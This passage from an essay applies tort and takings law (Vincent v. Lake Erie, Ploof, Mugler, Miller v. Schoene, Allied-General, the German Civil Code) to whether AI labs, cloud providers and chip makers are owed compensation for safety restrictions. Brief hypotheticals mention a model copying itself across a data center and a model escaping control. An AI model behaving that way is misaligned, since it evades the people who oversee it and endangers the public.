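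Even if the argument does extend that far, the lab could still be compensated, because Spafford denies only that the infringer alone must pay. Eggert (2024), in *Compensating beneficiaries*, similarly argues that a permissible infringement can create a duty of compensation that falls on someone other than the infringer. When the infringer is a government, the public pays in any case, so sharing the loss across the public would look much the same as paying the lab from the treasury.

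Luck egalitarianism weakens the lab's claim in two other ways. First, Spafford's calculations assume that everyone starts out equal. If a lab's shareholders are much richer than the average taxpayer, equality gives some reason not to pay them. Second, luck egalitarians commonly hold that people should bear the losses from gambles they could have avoided, such as buying a risky stock. An investor who bought into an AI company in late 2026, when its own chief executive was asking for legal limits, could hardly claim that those limits were unforeseeable. A firm that bought its chips many years earlier would have a better case.

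Defenders of the compensation thesis have an argument from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who thought that the reason behind a duty survives its breach and then supports the next best thing. A passenger who forgets to pay a bus fare still has reason to help keep the buses running, and so should mail a check. Spafford objects that every other passenger has the same reason, so Gardner cannot explain why the forgetful one in particular should pay. This is a good objection in the bus case but seems weaker in the cabin case, because the duty to respect the owner's property is a duty about one's own conduct toward that owner. Alan's regret about his promise to Belma is similar, since nobody else could feel it on his behalf.

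### Why the law pays for land but not for speech

The law does not follow either side consistently. A government that rightly takes land for a hospital pays the owner, but Schauer points out that it typically pays nothing when it rightly overrides other constitutional rights. If a hostile crowd threatens mass violence and the police cannot control it, they may stop a speaker who has done nothing wrong, and the speaker gets no redress. A court may close a criminal trial for national security reasons unrelated to the defendant, who loses the right to a public trial and receives nothing for it. In 2003 the Supreme Court let the University of Michigan's law school consider race in admissions, in a ruling it has since abandoned. The Court treated the interest in diversity as strong enough to override Barbara Grutter's right to equal treatment, and nobody suggested that the university owed her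 anything.

Schauer offers two solutions and does not choose between them. One is that the difference is a real anomaly, and that governments should consider paying or otherwise making amends to everyone whose rights they justifiably override. American courts already award damages for wrongful violations of the same rights, so putting a price on lost liberty is not the obstacle. Legislatures sometimes pay for justified ones too. In 2020 Congress required many employers to give paid leave to workers under quarantine orders, and reimbursed the employers through tax credits.

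The other solution is to define rights differently. A criminal defendant has no right to go free, only a right not to be imprisoned unless the state proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Perhaps the right to free speech is similarly a right not to be silenced unless the government has an especially strong reason. If the government had such a reason, the speaker received everything the right guaranteed and has lost nothing that calls for compensation. On this account, the government's payments for land it takes need explaining. Schauer suggests that the reason for them may be the wording of the Takings Clause, or a long habit of regarding land as more real than other things people have rights to.

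This account fits American constitutional law quite well but the cabin case poorly. If the owner had only a right that intruders have a strong reason, the backpacker's reason was as strong as any, so the owner could not ask for compensation. Someone who adopts the account has to reject Thomson and Feinberg's starting judgment that the backpacker owes compensation, or explain why property is special. The law also treats some justified harms to property differently from others. Steel (2026), in *Compensation for Permissible Harm*, compares the rules for defense, private necessity, public necessity and action against a common enemy, and concludes that some of the odd differences are justified while others require changes in the law.

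### Property, liberty and speech in a training ban

A ban on large training runs can be classed as a limit on property, liberty or speech. It looks like a limit on property because it leaves a firm's chips idle or in less profitable use. It also looks like a limit on liberty because it forbids an activity, which makes it closer to a quarantine than to the seizure of a farm. If the rule also bars the firm from publishing its code or model weights, it begins to look like a limit on speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it is much less clear that this protection extends to model weights or to training a model.

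If people expect payment only for property, their expectation depends more on how a loss is described than on its size. Two labs might plan the same model and lose it to the same ban, though one owns its chips and the other rents them by the hour from a cloud company. The first lab can point to its own idle machines, while the second has lost only the freedom to do something. The researchers, who may have given years to the project, have even less to point to. A lawyer could easily explain why the public might compensate only the first lab, but it is hard to see why it should.

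Schauer's first solution would remove the difference by giving both labs a claim to some redress, along with many other people whose liberty governments restrict for good reasons. The heightened-justification account would remove it by compensating neither, if the government had a strong enough reason for the ban. If a firm fighting a ban persuades a court that training is speech, the government will need a stronger justification, but if the government has one, the firm will probably get no money.

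## Vincent v. Lake Erie and payment for emergency damage

American tort law sometimes makes people pay for damage they were right to cause. The leading case is the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), in which a ship battered a dock during a storm.

On November 27, 1905, the crew of the steamship Reynolds were unloading cargo at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm came in from the northeast. When they finished at about ten that night, the wind was blowing at fifty miles an hour and getting stronger. The captain signaled for a tug, but none could come in the storm. The ship would probably have drifted away if the crew had let go of the lines, so they kept it tied up and replaced any line that broke or frayed, sometimes with a heavier one. Wind and waves kept lifting the ship and throwing it against the dock. The dock's owners sued the ship's owner,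 the Lake Erie Transportation Company, and a jury set the damage at $500.

The dock owners argued that the crew had been negligent in staying at the dock. One witness thought the crew could have hauled the ship into a slip, at worst running aground on a soft, muddy bank. Justice O'Brien, writing for the majority, answered that the law required only ordinary prudence, and that holding the ship at the dock was good seamanship. The company still had to pay, because the crew had "deliberately and by their direct efforts" kept the ship where it would damage the dock. If the storm had disabled the ship and thrown it against the dock, the company would have owed nothing.

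O'Brien compared the damage to a case in which the crew took a valuable cable lying on the dock to moor the ship more securely. However good their reason, the cable's owner could surely recover its value. O'Brien added that, according to theologians, a starving man may take the food he needs without guilt but should pay for it once he can. Weinrib explains in *Theology in Vincent v Lake Erie* that theologians were in fact divided. Some medieval and early modern scholastics regarded the taking as a matter of justice and thought the starving man owed compensation, while others regarded it as a matter of charity and thought he did not.

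### The dissent and a Canadian sequel

Justice Lewis dissented, joined by Justice Jaggard. Lewis pointed out that, on the majority's own reasoning, the company would have owed nothing if the first ropes had held or the captain had used stronger ones from the start. So the company was paying because its captain had failed to foresee a storm that nobody could have foreseen. Lewis also thought that a person who builds a dock on navigable water, and contracts with shipowners to let them moor at it, accepts the risk that a storm will trap a ship there.

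The first argument succeeds against the majority's opinion as written, but the majority did not need to rely on the new ropes. If the crew could have cast off and chose not to, they used the dock to save the ship whether or not any rope broke. The argument from the contract is harder to answer, because a dock owner can charge enough to cover an occasional storm, whereas the owner of Feinberg's mountain cabin never agreed to let anyone in.

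A Canadian court considered very similar facts in 1967, after a ship crushed part of a wharf at Harbour Grace, Newfoundland, in hurricane-force winds. Repairs cost $6,500. Sussmann, in *The Defence of Private Necessity and the Problem of Compensation*, reports that the court denied the wharf owner damages and said that, if forced to choose, it would lean toward Lewis's view. But this crew would probably also have damaged the wharf if they had tried to leave, so it is doubtful that they sacrificed the wharf to save the ship. Sussmann adds that the wharf owner benefited from the mooring because it owned the coal on board.

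### Incomplete privilege

The other half of the American rule comes from the Vermont Supreme Court's *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908). In November 1904 a storm on Lake Champlain caught Sylvester Ploof in his sloop with his wife and two of their children. He tied up at a private dock on Henry Putnam's island. Putnam's caretaker untied the sloop, and the storm drove it ashore, destroying it and injuring the family. The court refused Putnam's request to dismiss the claim before trial. It held that if the facts were as Ploof alleged, the emergency justified the mooring and Putnam could be liable because his caretaker untied the sloop.

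Ploof won $650 at the trial in 1909. Vogel (2001), in *Cases in Context*, found that the caretaker had known who was at the dock. The Ploofs were a poor family who lived on their boat and carried firewood around the lake, and the owners of summer houses accused them of stealing. The judges did not discuss any of this. The right to shelter in a storm evidently did not depend on whether the dock's owner trusted the people in the boat.

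Together, the two cases mean that the owner of a dock may not turn a boat away in a storm, and the boat's owner must pay for any damage it does. The Minnesota Supreme Court itself said that Ploof would have had to pay if he had stayed and the sloop had harmed the dock. In 1926 Francis Bohlen, a Harvard law professor, named this combination an *incomplete privilege*. In an emergency, the property owner loses the usual power to stop the intrusion. The intruder owes nothing if the intrusion is harmless, but remains liable for "any material harm".

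Some lawyers found this illogical. The American writer Thomas Cooley thought that if the person entering had to pay, the entry must be unlawful, so the owner could resist it. Sussmann thinks English law made the same assumption and concluded that whoever acts lawfully cannot be liable. Bohlen answers that the power to keep someone out is separate from the claim to payment, so an emergency can suspend the power without affecting the claim. This seems right, and the idea is familiar from other settings. For example, a homeowner whose land the state needs for a road cannot refuse to sell but still gets the price.

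The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, adopted the rule in its Restatements, which summarize the law. One of its examples resembles Thomson's case of the child and the locked box. A pharmacist refuses to sell the only available medicine that could save a customer's life. The customer may take it, but owes the pharmacist its value.

### Why the company had to pay

Scholars have offered several explanations of why the company owed money. All of them fit what happened in Duluth, so distinguishing them requires changing the facts. In one variation, the ropes snap and the ship sinks anyway, after doing $500 of damage to the dock. In another, the ship is in no danger, and the captain does the same damage by tying a stranger's drifting boat to the dock.

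Feinberg and Thomson would say that the dock owners kept their property right during the storm. If so, the company owes the $500 even though the ship sank, because the crew damaged the dock whether or not their plan worked. The captain who rescues the stranger also owes compensation, although Thomson might let him share the cost with the stranger, and perhaps with the dock owners.

The right that survived must have been a right against damage to the dock, since *Ploof* shows that a storm suspends the right to keep boats away from it. A critic could reply that if the storm made the damage permissible as well as the mooring, only a right to payment remains, and that right is what needed explaining.

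Keating argues that the wrong would have been to refuse payment. Before the storm, the company bore most of the risk that bad weather would wreck its ship, and by staying at the dock its crew moved part of that risk onto the dock's owners. Keating thinks that without payment this would be unfair to the owners in two ways, since the company would keep a gain it had not paid for and the owners would suffer a loss merely because it suited the company.

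If the ship sinks, the company has no gain to keep, but the dock owners have still suffered a loss for its sake, so Keating's reasoning probably still requires payment. In the stranger's case, the same reasoning weighs against charging the captain, because he had no loss of his own to pass on and paying would leave him worse off for his kindness. The natural person to charge is the stranger, whose boat would otherwise have been wrecked.

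Dennis Klimchuk's *Necessity and Restitution* and Sussmann's article both connect the debt with *unjust enrichment*, the law requiring people to return benefits they have no right to keep at another's expense. Sussmann likes this approach because it avoids arguments about fault. The shipowner is liable "not as the doer of the act, but as its beneficiary". On this view, the rescued stranger should pay and the captain should not. If the ship sinks, the company seems to owe nothing, since it has no benefit to return.

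Unjust enrichment does not easily explain the amount owed. Sussmann imagines someone who does $5,000 of damage to save property worth $15,000. Nobody thinks the owner of the damaged property should receive the full $15,000 gain. The Institute's Restatement of Restitution, published in 1937, sets the payment at "the amount of harm done". A defender can say that the true benefit was the use of the dock and that the damage was the price of that use. But then the company would have to pay even if its ship sank, because the ship still had a night's shelter, and this makes the account much more like the others.

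The last explanation is *strict liability*, under which a person pays for harm without having been at fault. The company would then pay for the damage even if the ship sank, and the captain would pay for rescuing the stranger. Strict liability can't cover all harm, though, because the court said that the company would have owed nothing if a disabled ship had been thrown against the dock. The legal scholar George Fletcher proposed a different limit in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). He defended a principle of reciprocity, under which liability depends on how much risk each party imposes on the other, unless there is an excuse. A steamship in a gale is much more dangerous to a dock than a dock is to a steamship, so the shipowner pays.

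Many people seem comfortable with some liability of this kind. In four studies about accidents between strangers, reported in *Must Torts Be Wrongs?*, Sanders, Kugler and colleagues found that in some situations a substantial percentage of participants held people liable who had not been negligent. This is only indirect evidence about the Duluth case, because the crew there deliberately kept retying the ship to the dock.

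### Christie's complaint

The law professor George Christie thinks philosophers have built far too much on this one decision. In *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co* (2006), he points out that nobody's life was at stake in Duluth. The crew were safe enough to keep changing the ropes, and the worst anyone predicted was that the ship would get stuck in the mud. The case was therefore about damaging property to save more valuable property, whereas Feinberg's backpacker was saving his life.

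Christie argues that courts have generally not required payment when lives were at stake. In Mouse's Case, an English decision of 1609, a storm threatened to sink a barge carrying 47 passengers, and one of them threw another's casket overboard. The court held that everyone had to bear their own loss "for the safeguard and life of a man" unless the ferryman had overloaded the barge. In a case that reached the House of Lords in the 1950s, the crew of a tanker discharged its oil to stop the ship from breaking up, and the owner of the polluted shore recovered nothing.

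Maritime law makes the same distinction. When a crew throws cargo overboard to save a ship, the owners of the ship and of all the cargo share the loss in proportion to what each had at risk. If the ship was worth $600,000, the lost cargo $100,000 and the remaining cargo $300,000, each owner bears a loss of 10 percent of their stake, so the owner of the lost cargo gets $90,000. But the passengers whose lives the crew saved contribute nothing.

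The Restatements nevertheless require payment from people who damage property to save lives, though Christie found almost no support for this. According to the notes to the second Restatement (1965), there is "scarcely any authority" for its rule about movable goods. Christie found only one decision that clearly follows the rule, a 1974 Texas case in which the court relied solely on the Restatement. A driver who had swerved off the road to avoid an oncoming vehicle had to pay $270 for damage to a neighbor's land.

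Christie also thinks the rule is bad policy. A pilot making an emergency landing should not have to think about whether a smooth field contains expensive flower beds. The rule might discourage rescues too, because anyone who destroyed property to save a third person would have to pay for it. Legal writers have disagreed about whether such rescuers should pay. Bohlen thought they owed nothing, the first Restatement of 1934 took no position, and the second held them liable.

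The historical part of this argument is quite strong, but the cases are few, and some support it less than Christie suggests. Sussmann notes that the judges treated the tanker case purely as a question of negligence, so it hardly settles what someone owes for deliberate damage. The point about the pilot is also weak, since someone about to crash is unlikely to worry about paying for damaged flowers. The concern about rescuers is stronger, though charging the person rescued could address it.

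Christie allows that the backpacker may have a moral debt. He thinks its size depends on custom and on how rich each party is, and that it might range from thanks to more than the full value of the damage. This is close to the view of Thomson, who also let the debt fall short of the full cost. Christie mainly objects to inferring the moral principle from the legal decision. Thomson and Feinberg do not rely on that inference, because they began with cases about a drug and a cabin and asked readers to judge for themselves. But anyone who tells a court that an AI lab should be paid because of *Vincent* does rely on it.

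### From the dock to the lab

*Vincent* differs from a case in which a government stops a lab's training run to protect everyone. The shipowner in *Vincent* kept the benefit of the damage it did, and the dock threatened nobody. Stopping the training run benefits the public, and the run itself is the source of the danger.

AI could produce cases much closer to Vincent. Suppose a cloud company finds that one customer's model is copying itself across the company's machines. To save its data center, the company wipes every machine in the building, including those used by an uninvolved second customer who was halfway through a training run. The company acted reasonably, but it destroyed something harmless to protect its own property. Unless their contract said otherwise, the second customer would have an excellent claim under the rule of incomplete privilege.

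Unjust enrichment is the weakest basis for compensation when the government orders a lab not to train a model, because the lab's claim then depends on whether the public actually gained. If the model would have been harmless, stopping it saved nobody, and the lab gets nothing. If the model would have killed millions of people, the lab can claim to have conferred an immense benefit by not training it. This is surely backwards. Counting the reduction in risk as the benefit, judged on the evidence available at the time, would give the harmless lab something too, but a lab's claim would still depend on how dangerous its model had appeared.

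The theory works better when someone gains something they can use, which a plain order to stop does not provide. If a government took over a lab's chips to run its own safety research, it would be like a crew that used the cable lying on the dock. The AI Futures Project's proposal for compulsory, published safety research is a milder case. Rival firms could use work that another firm had paid for, and it seems fair to ask them to contribute.

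Keating's explanation can still hold, depending on who originally faced the risk. In Vincent, the storm threatened the company's ship, and the crew shifted some of the loss to the dock owner. If a lab's training run threatens everyone else, the lab is the one shifting a risk to others, and a ban only returns the burden to the lab. But a government might also restrict a careful lab because it cannot tell careful labs from reckless ones, or because a ban without exceptions is easier to enforce. The careful lab would then bear a loss for the public's safety, and Keating's idea of fairness supports compensating it.

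A surviving property right does not depend on who benefits. But the $500 awarded in *Vincent* was for damage to the dock, not for business the owners lost while the Reynolds occupied their berth. A lab whose chips sit idle has likewise lost business, while the chips themselves are undamaged apart from aging. If officials instead erased a finished model, the loss would be much closer to the damage to the dock.

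Strict liability also still applies despite the change in who benefits, because a government that orders a halt knows it is imposing a cost. Yet tort law seldom compensates people for purely financial losses, even when someone was careless. Fletcher's version may even count against the lab. A firm training a dangerous model exposes the public to a much greater risk than the public imposes on it, so the lab is in the position of the steamship's owner.

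In his dissent, Lewis argued that a dock owner who contracts with ships takes the risk of a storm. A firm that started a run under MIRI's draft treaty, knowing that officials could pause it, would be in a similar position, and it could allow for the chance of a pause when deciding how much to spend.

The *Ploof* part of the rule carries over most easily. If a restriction is justified, the lab must stop first and claim the money afterward, just as Putnam could not set the sloop adrift to protect his dock.

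It is doubtful that the claim would succeed under this branch of the law. The Restatement of Restitution makes an exception for someone who acts to avert "a public catastrophe", and another for someone who destroys the thing that threatens the harm. O'Brien made a similar reservation in Vincent when he noted that nothing belonging to the dock's owners had endangered the ship.

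## The case that the source of the danger is owed nothing

The dock in Duluth threatened nobody, which may be why its owners deserved payment. Perhaps someone who damages another person's property to escape a danger should pay for it if the property was uninvolved, but owes nothing if it was the source of the danger. A hiker who burns a stranger's chair to keep warm should pay for it, but one who shoots a stranger's dog because it is attacking her need not.

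The argument for this rule starts from duties people already have. The chair's owner had no duty to keep the hiker warm, but the dog's owner had a duty to keep it from biting people. By shooting the dog, the hiker gets only the safety she was already entitled to. If she had to pay, she would be buying that safety from the person who should have provided it. A defender of the compensation thesis can accept this, because nobody has a right that other people put up with an attack.

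An AI lab is in the dog owner's position if its training run exposes other people to a serious risk of catastrophe. A ban would then only enforce a duty the lab already had.

### Two sections of the German Civil Code

German law treats damage to an uninvolved thing (*aggressive necessity*) separately from damage to the threatening thing (*defensive necessity*) (University of Tübingen, 2025). Under section 904 of the Civil Code, which covers aggressive necessity, owners must let others damage their property to avert a danger if the threatened harm is far greater than the damage, but they may claim compensation afterward (de la Durantaye, 2014, *Of Ships and Storms, and Damaged Docks*).

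Section 228 of Germany's civil code covers defensive necessity. In the translation in LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)* (2021), a person who damages a thing to ward off a danger it poses "does not act unlawfully" if the damage is necessary and not out of proportion to the danger. The person owes compensation only if they caused the danger.

Suppose a neighbor's dog attacks a child, and a passerby grabs an umbrella from a café table and breaks it over the dog, injuring the dog. The umbrella's owner can claim its price, but the dog's owner cannot claim the vet's bill. If the passerby had provoked the dog, the dog's owner could claim the bill as well.

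The owner of a dangerous thing also has less protection against the damage itself. A farmer could probably shoot a dog worth €500 to save a sheep worth €300, since the damage is not wildly out of proportion. The farmer could not wreck an uninvolved neighbor's €500 bicycle to save the same sheep. Some writers would protect bystanders even more. Chou, in *The Status of Aggressive Necessity/Emergency*, argues that a duty to sacrifice one's property for others is purely moral, so nobody can claim the sacrifice as a right.

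Section 228 does not require that the owner of the dangerous thing be at fault, but a comparable American rule does. Cohan (2007), in *Private and Public Necessity and the Violation of Property Rights*, quotes the second Restatement of Torts, under which people who enter land in an emergency must pay for the damage they do unless the landholder's wrongdoing or negligence caused the threat. Suppose lightning splits a healthy tree, and the neighbor it is about to fall on climbs the fence and cuts it down. The tree's owner was not negligent, so the American rule apparently entitles the owner to compensation that the German rule would deny. The Restatement of Restitution's exception for destroying the threatening thing is closer to German law.

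### A brewery, some cedars and a plutonium plant

In 1877, when making beer was legal in Kansas, Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina for $10,000. In 1880 Kansas voters amended the state constitution to forbid making or selling alcoholic drinks, except for medical, scientific and mechanical purposes, and a statute put the ban into effect in May 1881. The brewery was worth at most $2,500 for any other purpose, so the ban destroyed at least three-quarters of its value. Mugler kept brewing and selling beer, and the state fined him $100 in each of two cases.

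Judges disagreed about whether Kansas had to pay its brewers. *State of Kansas v. Walruff* (Oxford University Press) recounts a similar case in which federal judge Brewer ruled that a state could not ban a lawful business without compensation. He stressed that Kansas had directly prohibited the only use the brewery was designed for (*State v. Walruff*, Counsel Stack). A Kansas state judge replied that, on this principle, the state would have to buy out gambling houses and brothels before closing them.

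The US Supreme Court sided with the state in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887). Justice Harlan wrote that all owners hold their property under an implied obligation not to use it in ways that injure the community. Mugler could still sell the brewery or use it for something lawful. Harlan contrasted a ban on a harmful use with a case in which "unoffending property is taken away from an innocent owner". Brewing had been legal when Mugler built the brewery, but that did not help him because Kansas had never promised to leave its laws unchanged.

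Justice Field agreed that Mugler should lose but dissented in a companion case about another brewery. In that case, the statute required officials to destroy the beer on the premises along with the bottles, glasses and other equipment. Field thought that if the problem was the use of a building, the remedy was to stop that use. In his view, destroying bottles, which have many innocent uses, made nobody safer.

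Virginia's red cedars were much less obviously harmful than beer. Cedar rust is a fungus that lives alternately on red cedars and apple trees. It does the cedars little harm but spoils the apples and can eventually kill the apple trees. Under a 1914 law, if ten local landowners asked for an inspection and the state entomologist found the disease, he could order all red cedars within two miles of a threatened orchard to be cut down.

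Dr. Casper Miller owned about 200 cedars, which formed a windbreak and hedge along a driveway near New Market. Fischel (2004), in *The Law and Economics of Cedar-Apple Rust*, reports that the Miller family put their loss at $5,000 to $7,000, when the average American family earned about $2,300 a year. The Millers were allowed $100 for removal and could keep the wood.

In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Virginia owed the cedar owners nothing more. Justice Stone reasoned that the state had to sacrifice either the cedars or the apples, and that doing nothing would have been "none the less a choice". It could therefore save the trees that were worth more to the public. Stone declined to decide whether infected cedars were a nuisance, the legal term for a use of property that unreasonably harms others. He relied mainly on the value of the apples, whereas Harlan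 relied on the harm done by beer.

The third case, *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (1988), concerned a danger that other people might create. Reprocessing plants separate plutonium from spent nuclear fuel, and the plutonium can be used in new fuel or in bombs. Allied-General received a federal construction permit in December 1970 and built a reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, with the government's encouragement. In 1974 India carried out its first nuclear test, using plutonium from a reprocessing plant. In April 1977 President Carter announced that the United States would defer commercial reprocessing indefinitely, and that December the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ended most of its licensing proceedings. The plant never operated commercially, and Allied-General sued for $500 million.

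In *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (Cetient), the trial judge thought the suit premature because the Commission had never finally refused a license, but she said the company would lose anyway. She compared it to makers of artificial sweeteners, who lose money if researchers find that an ingredient causes cancer. She thought a business that would have kept the profits must also bear the loss.

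The appeals court ruled against the company as well. According to the Justice Department's *Brief For The United States In Opposition* (1988), the court relied partly on the line of cases that began with *Mugler* in holding that nobody has a protected right to use property in a way that endangers the public. It also held that the company had built the plant knowing that the law required a license and that the Commission had to consider national defense before granting one. Officials had encouraged the project but had never promised a license.

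### Blameless owners

The most obvious objection to the rule is that the owner of a dangerous thing may have done nothing wrong. Miller had not infected his cedars, and Mugler broke no law when he built his brewery. If both the owner and the people at risk are innocent, it seems harsh to make the owner bear the whole loss.

One answer is that the loss is often smaller than it looks. Cohan describes an 1816 New York case in which a passerby shot a vicious dog that a mad dog had recently bitten. Neighbors had asked the owner to kill or confine the dog, and he received no compensation. He was to blame, but even a blameless owner would have lost little, because a dog that may be rabid is worth almost nothing. Compensation should reflect what a thing was worth given the danger it posed.

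Suppose a training run would earn a lab $10 billion but has a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so a lab that had to pay for the damage would not start the run. The run is profitable only because the lab expects other people to bear most of the risk, and a ban that removes this advantage takes nothing from the lab that it was entitled to keep.

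This answer does not cover every case. When an owner loses something of real value through a danger that nobody could have foreseen, Spafford's argument about bad luck gives the public some reason to share the loss, as it would share the cost of an injury from a coyote. But that is a reason to help an unlucky person, and it applies much less to a company that knowingly builds something risky for profit.

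### Cedars without orchards

Miller's trees harmed nobody until people planted apple trees nearby. Cedar rust cannot spread from one cedar to another, or from one apple tree to another, so removing either species would have ended the disease. Red cedars had grown in Virginia long before anyone planted apples there commercially, so the cedar owners could fairly say that the apple trees were the intruders.

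Economists sometimes generalize this point. Every harm needs both a cause and a victim, so on their view it is arbitrary to call one of them the source. But people do not usually find it arbitrary to blame the dog rather than the child, because the dog's owner had a duty to restrain it and the child had no duty to stay out of its reach. The cedar case likewise depends on whether the apple growers already had a claim that their neighbors not keep cedars, and it seems that they did not. Fischel notes that, unlike an ordinary nuisance, a cedar does not strike people as something a neighbor should not have.

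If that is right, the Millers were closer to bystanders than to owners of a dangerous thing, and they should have received payment. The legal scholar Richard Epstein reached the same conclusion, largely because the cedars were only passive carriers. This conclusion also fits the original law, which the apple growers drafted and which included a fund, raised by a special tax on apple trees, to compensate cedar owners. According to Fischel, the growers began to resist claims for lost property value because they feared that opportunistic landowners would drain the fund.

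Fischel nevertheless thinks the case was rightly decided. He argues that people at the time generally accepted that the more valuable crop should take priority, as it had in earlier conflicts over diseases of wheat and white pine. This justifies cutting down the cedars, but not refusing to pay for them. His better argument is that assessing thousands of small claims would have cost more than the claims were worth. Courts in West Virginia did allow compensation under a nearly identical law, and the sums were tiny. That argument would not apply if a government restricted a few AI labs with billions of dollars at stake.

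### Calling any rule a safety rule

Governments can describe almost any restriction as preventing harm. A rule against building houses on a meadow gives the neighbors a pleasant view, but a legislature could also say that it prevents the harm of spoiling the view. If that description were enough to exempt governments from paying compensation, they would rarely have to pay. Justice Scalia raised this worry in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a later case on takings.

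Harlan answered in *Mugler* that courts should look for a law's real object and reject a police regulation that is only a pretext. This is rather weak protection, because he also told judges to make every possible presumption in the law's favor, and a legislature can sincerely adopt a rule that isn't aimed at a harm.

A better test is whether other people had grounds for complaint before the legislature acted. Nobody has a general claim to a view across someone else's meadow, so a government that wants to preserve the view should pay. People do have a claim that their neighbors not poison the river or store explosives under a school, even if no statute mentions it. By the same test, people can complain about a company that exposes them to a serious risk of death, but not about one that keeps its safety research to itself, unless doing so conceals a danger the company created. A government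 that made a lab publish research for its rivals to use could therefore not as easily avoid paying by calling the requirement a safety rule.

It also matters whether stopping the owner's activity removes the danger or only helps with a danger that comes from somewhere else. Barnwell was partly a danger in itself, because thieves might have stolen plutonium from it. But Carter was also worried about other countries' nuclear programs, and the trial judge assumed for the purposes of the case that the government had given up reprocessing as a "bargaining chip" in seeking international agreement. To that extent, Allied-General was like the owner of the chair, whose property helped someone escape a danger the property had not created. The company's knowledge that it might not get a license is therefore a better reason to deny it payment than the danger of plutonium.

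### Labs that train frontier models

Among AI firms, a lab that trains a frontier model is the clearest source of danger. If a training run might produce a model that nobody can control, stopping the run removes a danger that the public already had a claim not to face. The lab's claim to compensation is weaker than Mugler's, because beer does much of its harm to people who choose to drink it.

Not every restricted lab would be in this position. Virginia's entomologist could condemn healthy cedars along with infected ones, and a limit on computing power would stop harmless runs along with dangerous ones. A lab that could show its run was harmless would be more like a bystander. In 1891 Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, held that the owner of a horse was owed compensation after officials killed it, mistakenly believing it had a contagious disease. Holmes thought it important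 that the owner had had no chance to contest the diagnosis. The cedar owners could dispute the distance to the nearest orchard, but not whether their trees were infected. A lab under a fixed limit on FLOP could likewise dispute the size of its run but not its danger. Even a risky run may never cause harm, and the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that prohibiting a risky activity that might have proved harmless sometimes calls for compensation.

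Suppose also that American officials think a careful lab's run is safe, but stop it because China will not halt its own labs otherwise. The lab is then giving something up to protect everyone from a danger in another country, so it has a good moral claim to payment. The outcome in *Allied-General* suggests that an American court might not agree, but the lab could point out that it never needed a license to train its models, unlike Allied-General, which always needed one to operate its plant.

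Field's complaint about the bottles is relevant too. A dangerous training run does not make the chips dangerous, since they can also serve customers or predict the weather. If officials seized or destroyed the chips when an order to stop the run would have been enough, the lab should be paid for the chips, even if it gets nothing for the lost run.

### Cloud companies that rent out chips

A cloud company that rents chips to a lab does no training itself, and is more like a landlord whose tenant is building a bomb in the garage. The police may have to damage the garage to reach the bomb, and a landlord who knew nothing about it seems to be a bystander. But the landlord has no claim to the rent the tenant would have paid to keep building the bomb there.

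Suppose a data center earns $10 million a day, $3 million from one lab's dangerous run and the rest from hospitals, shops and universities. Inspectors cannot tell which machines the lab is using, so they shut down the whole building for ten days, and the company loses $100 million. If bystanders are owed compensation and sources of danger are not, the company should be able to claim the $70 million it lost from its other customers, whose work threatened nobody, but not the $30 million it lost from the lab's run.

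The company's claim weakens if it knew what the lab was doing. The New York dog owner had heard repeated complaints and let the dog run loose anyway. A cloud company that ignored warnings about a customer, or refused to make legally required checks on who its customers were, would bear some responsibility for the danger. Under the rule Cohan quotes, a landholder whose negligence caused the threat would have no claim.

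A government might also leave the cloud company alone and ban its largest customer from training. Precedent suggests that the cloud company would then have a weak legal claim to compensation. NL Industries had built an expensive fleet to carry spent fuel to Barnwell, and the fleet became useless when the plant did not open. In Justia's *Nl Industries, Inc., Plaintiff-appellant, v. the United States, Defendant-appellee* (1988), the appeals court held that losing a customer in this way was not a taking. NL Industries was morally more innocent than Allied-General, since it did not separate any plutonium. But the government had not used or damaged the company's property, and every regulation causes someone to lose a customer.

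### Chip makers whose products others might misuse

A chip maker is one step further from the danger. Its chips are necessary for a large training run, but so are electricity and cooling water, and few people would call the water company a source of danger. To count as one, a supplier must do more than contribute causally, for example by selling a product with few safe uses or by knowing what a particular buyer intends.

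The company in *Allied-General* lost even though other people would have built the feared bombs, but that does not settle the matter against chip makers. Anyone who stole enough separated plutonium would have had the material for a bomb, and so would have overcome one of the main obstacles to building one. Someone who steals an AI chip still needs thousands more, as well as the data and the skill to use them. Most buyers also use the chips for harmless work, so the maker is more like a supplier of bottles to Kansas breweries than a brewer.

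Whether a chip maker is owed compensation depends on the kind of rule. If a government forbids sales to a buyer whom it reasonably expects to build a dangerous AI model, the maker loses nothing it was entitled to, just as a gun shop has no claim to the profit from selling to a would-be murderer. If a government bans all sales of a chip because a few buyers might misuse it, the maker is mostly a bystander bearing a cost for public safety. A requirement to add location tracking is somewhere in between. The cost is part of selling a product responsibly, like the cost of seat belts, which car makers do not expect the public to pay.

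### Labs' own warnings

Executives at leading AI companies have said that their own technology could one day threaten humanity's existence. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon* discusses whether anyone could therefore sue to stop it. A government could also quote these statements against a lab that asked for compensation.

The warnings are evidence of danger, but how strong that evidence is depends on what a lab said. "AI could destroy humanity" is a claim about the technology in general, perhaps about models that nobody has built or that a rival might build carelessly, and it could be true even if the lab's current run is safe. But if a lab's own assessment gave its next model a 2 percent chance of escaping control, the lab could hardly argue that stopping that model was like destroying a harmless cedar.

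A lab's warnings also show that it expected regulation. This matters under *Allied-General*, but it puts an outspoken lab at little disadvantage, because its rivals could read the warnings too.

Labs often reply that if they stopped, someone less careful would build the same model. That may be a good reason for a lab to continue when no law stops it, but not for paying the lab when a law stops everyone. If two dogs are attacking a child and both are killed to save the child, the owner of one cannot demand payment on the grounds that the other would have bitten the child anyway.

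Asking for a restriction does not mean giving up a claim to compensation. As a member of the Virginia House of Delegates in 1914, Miller voted for the cedar law, which passed 88 to 0. That law included the fund for cedar owners, so he could consistently ask for money when the state ordered his own trees cut down. Similarly, Amodei could support a speed limit on AI research and still argue that a particular firm deserved payment for a particular loss.

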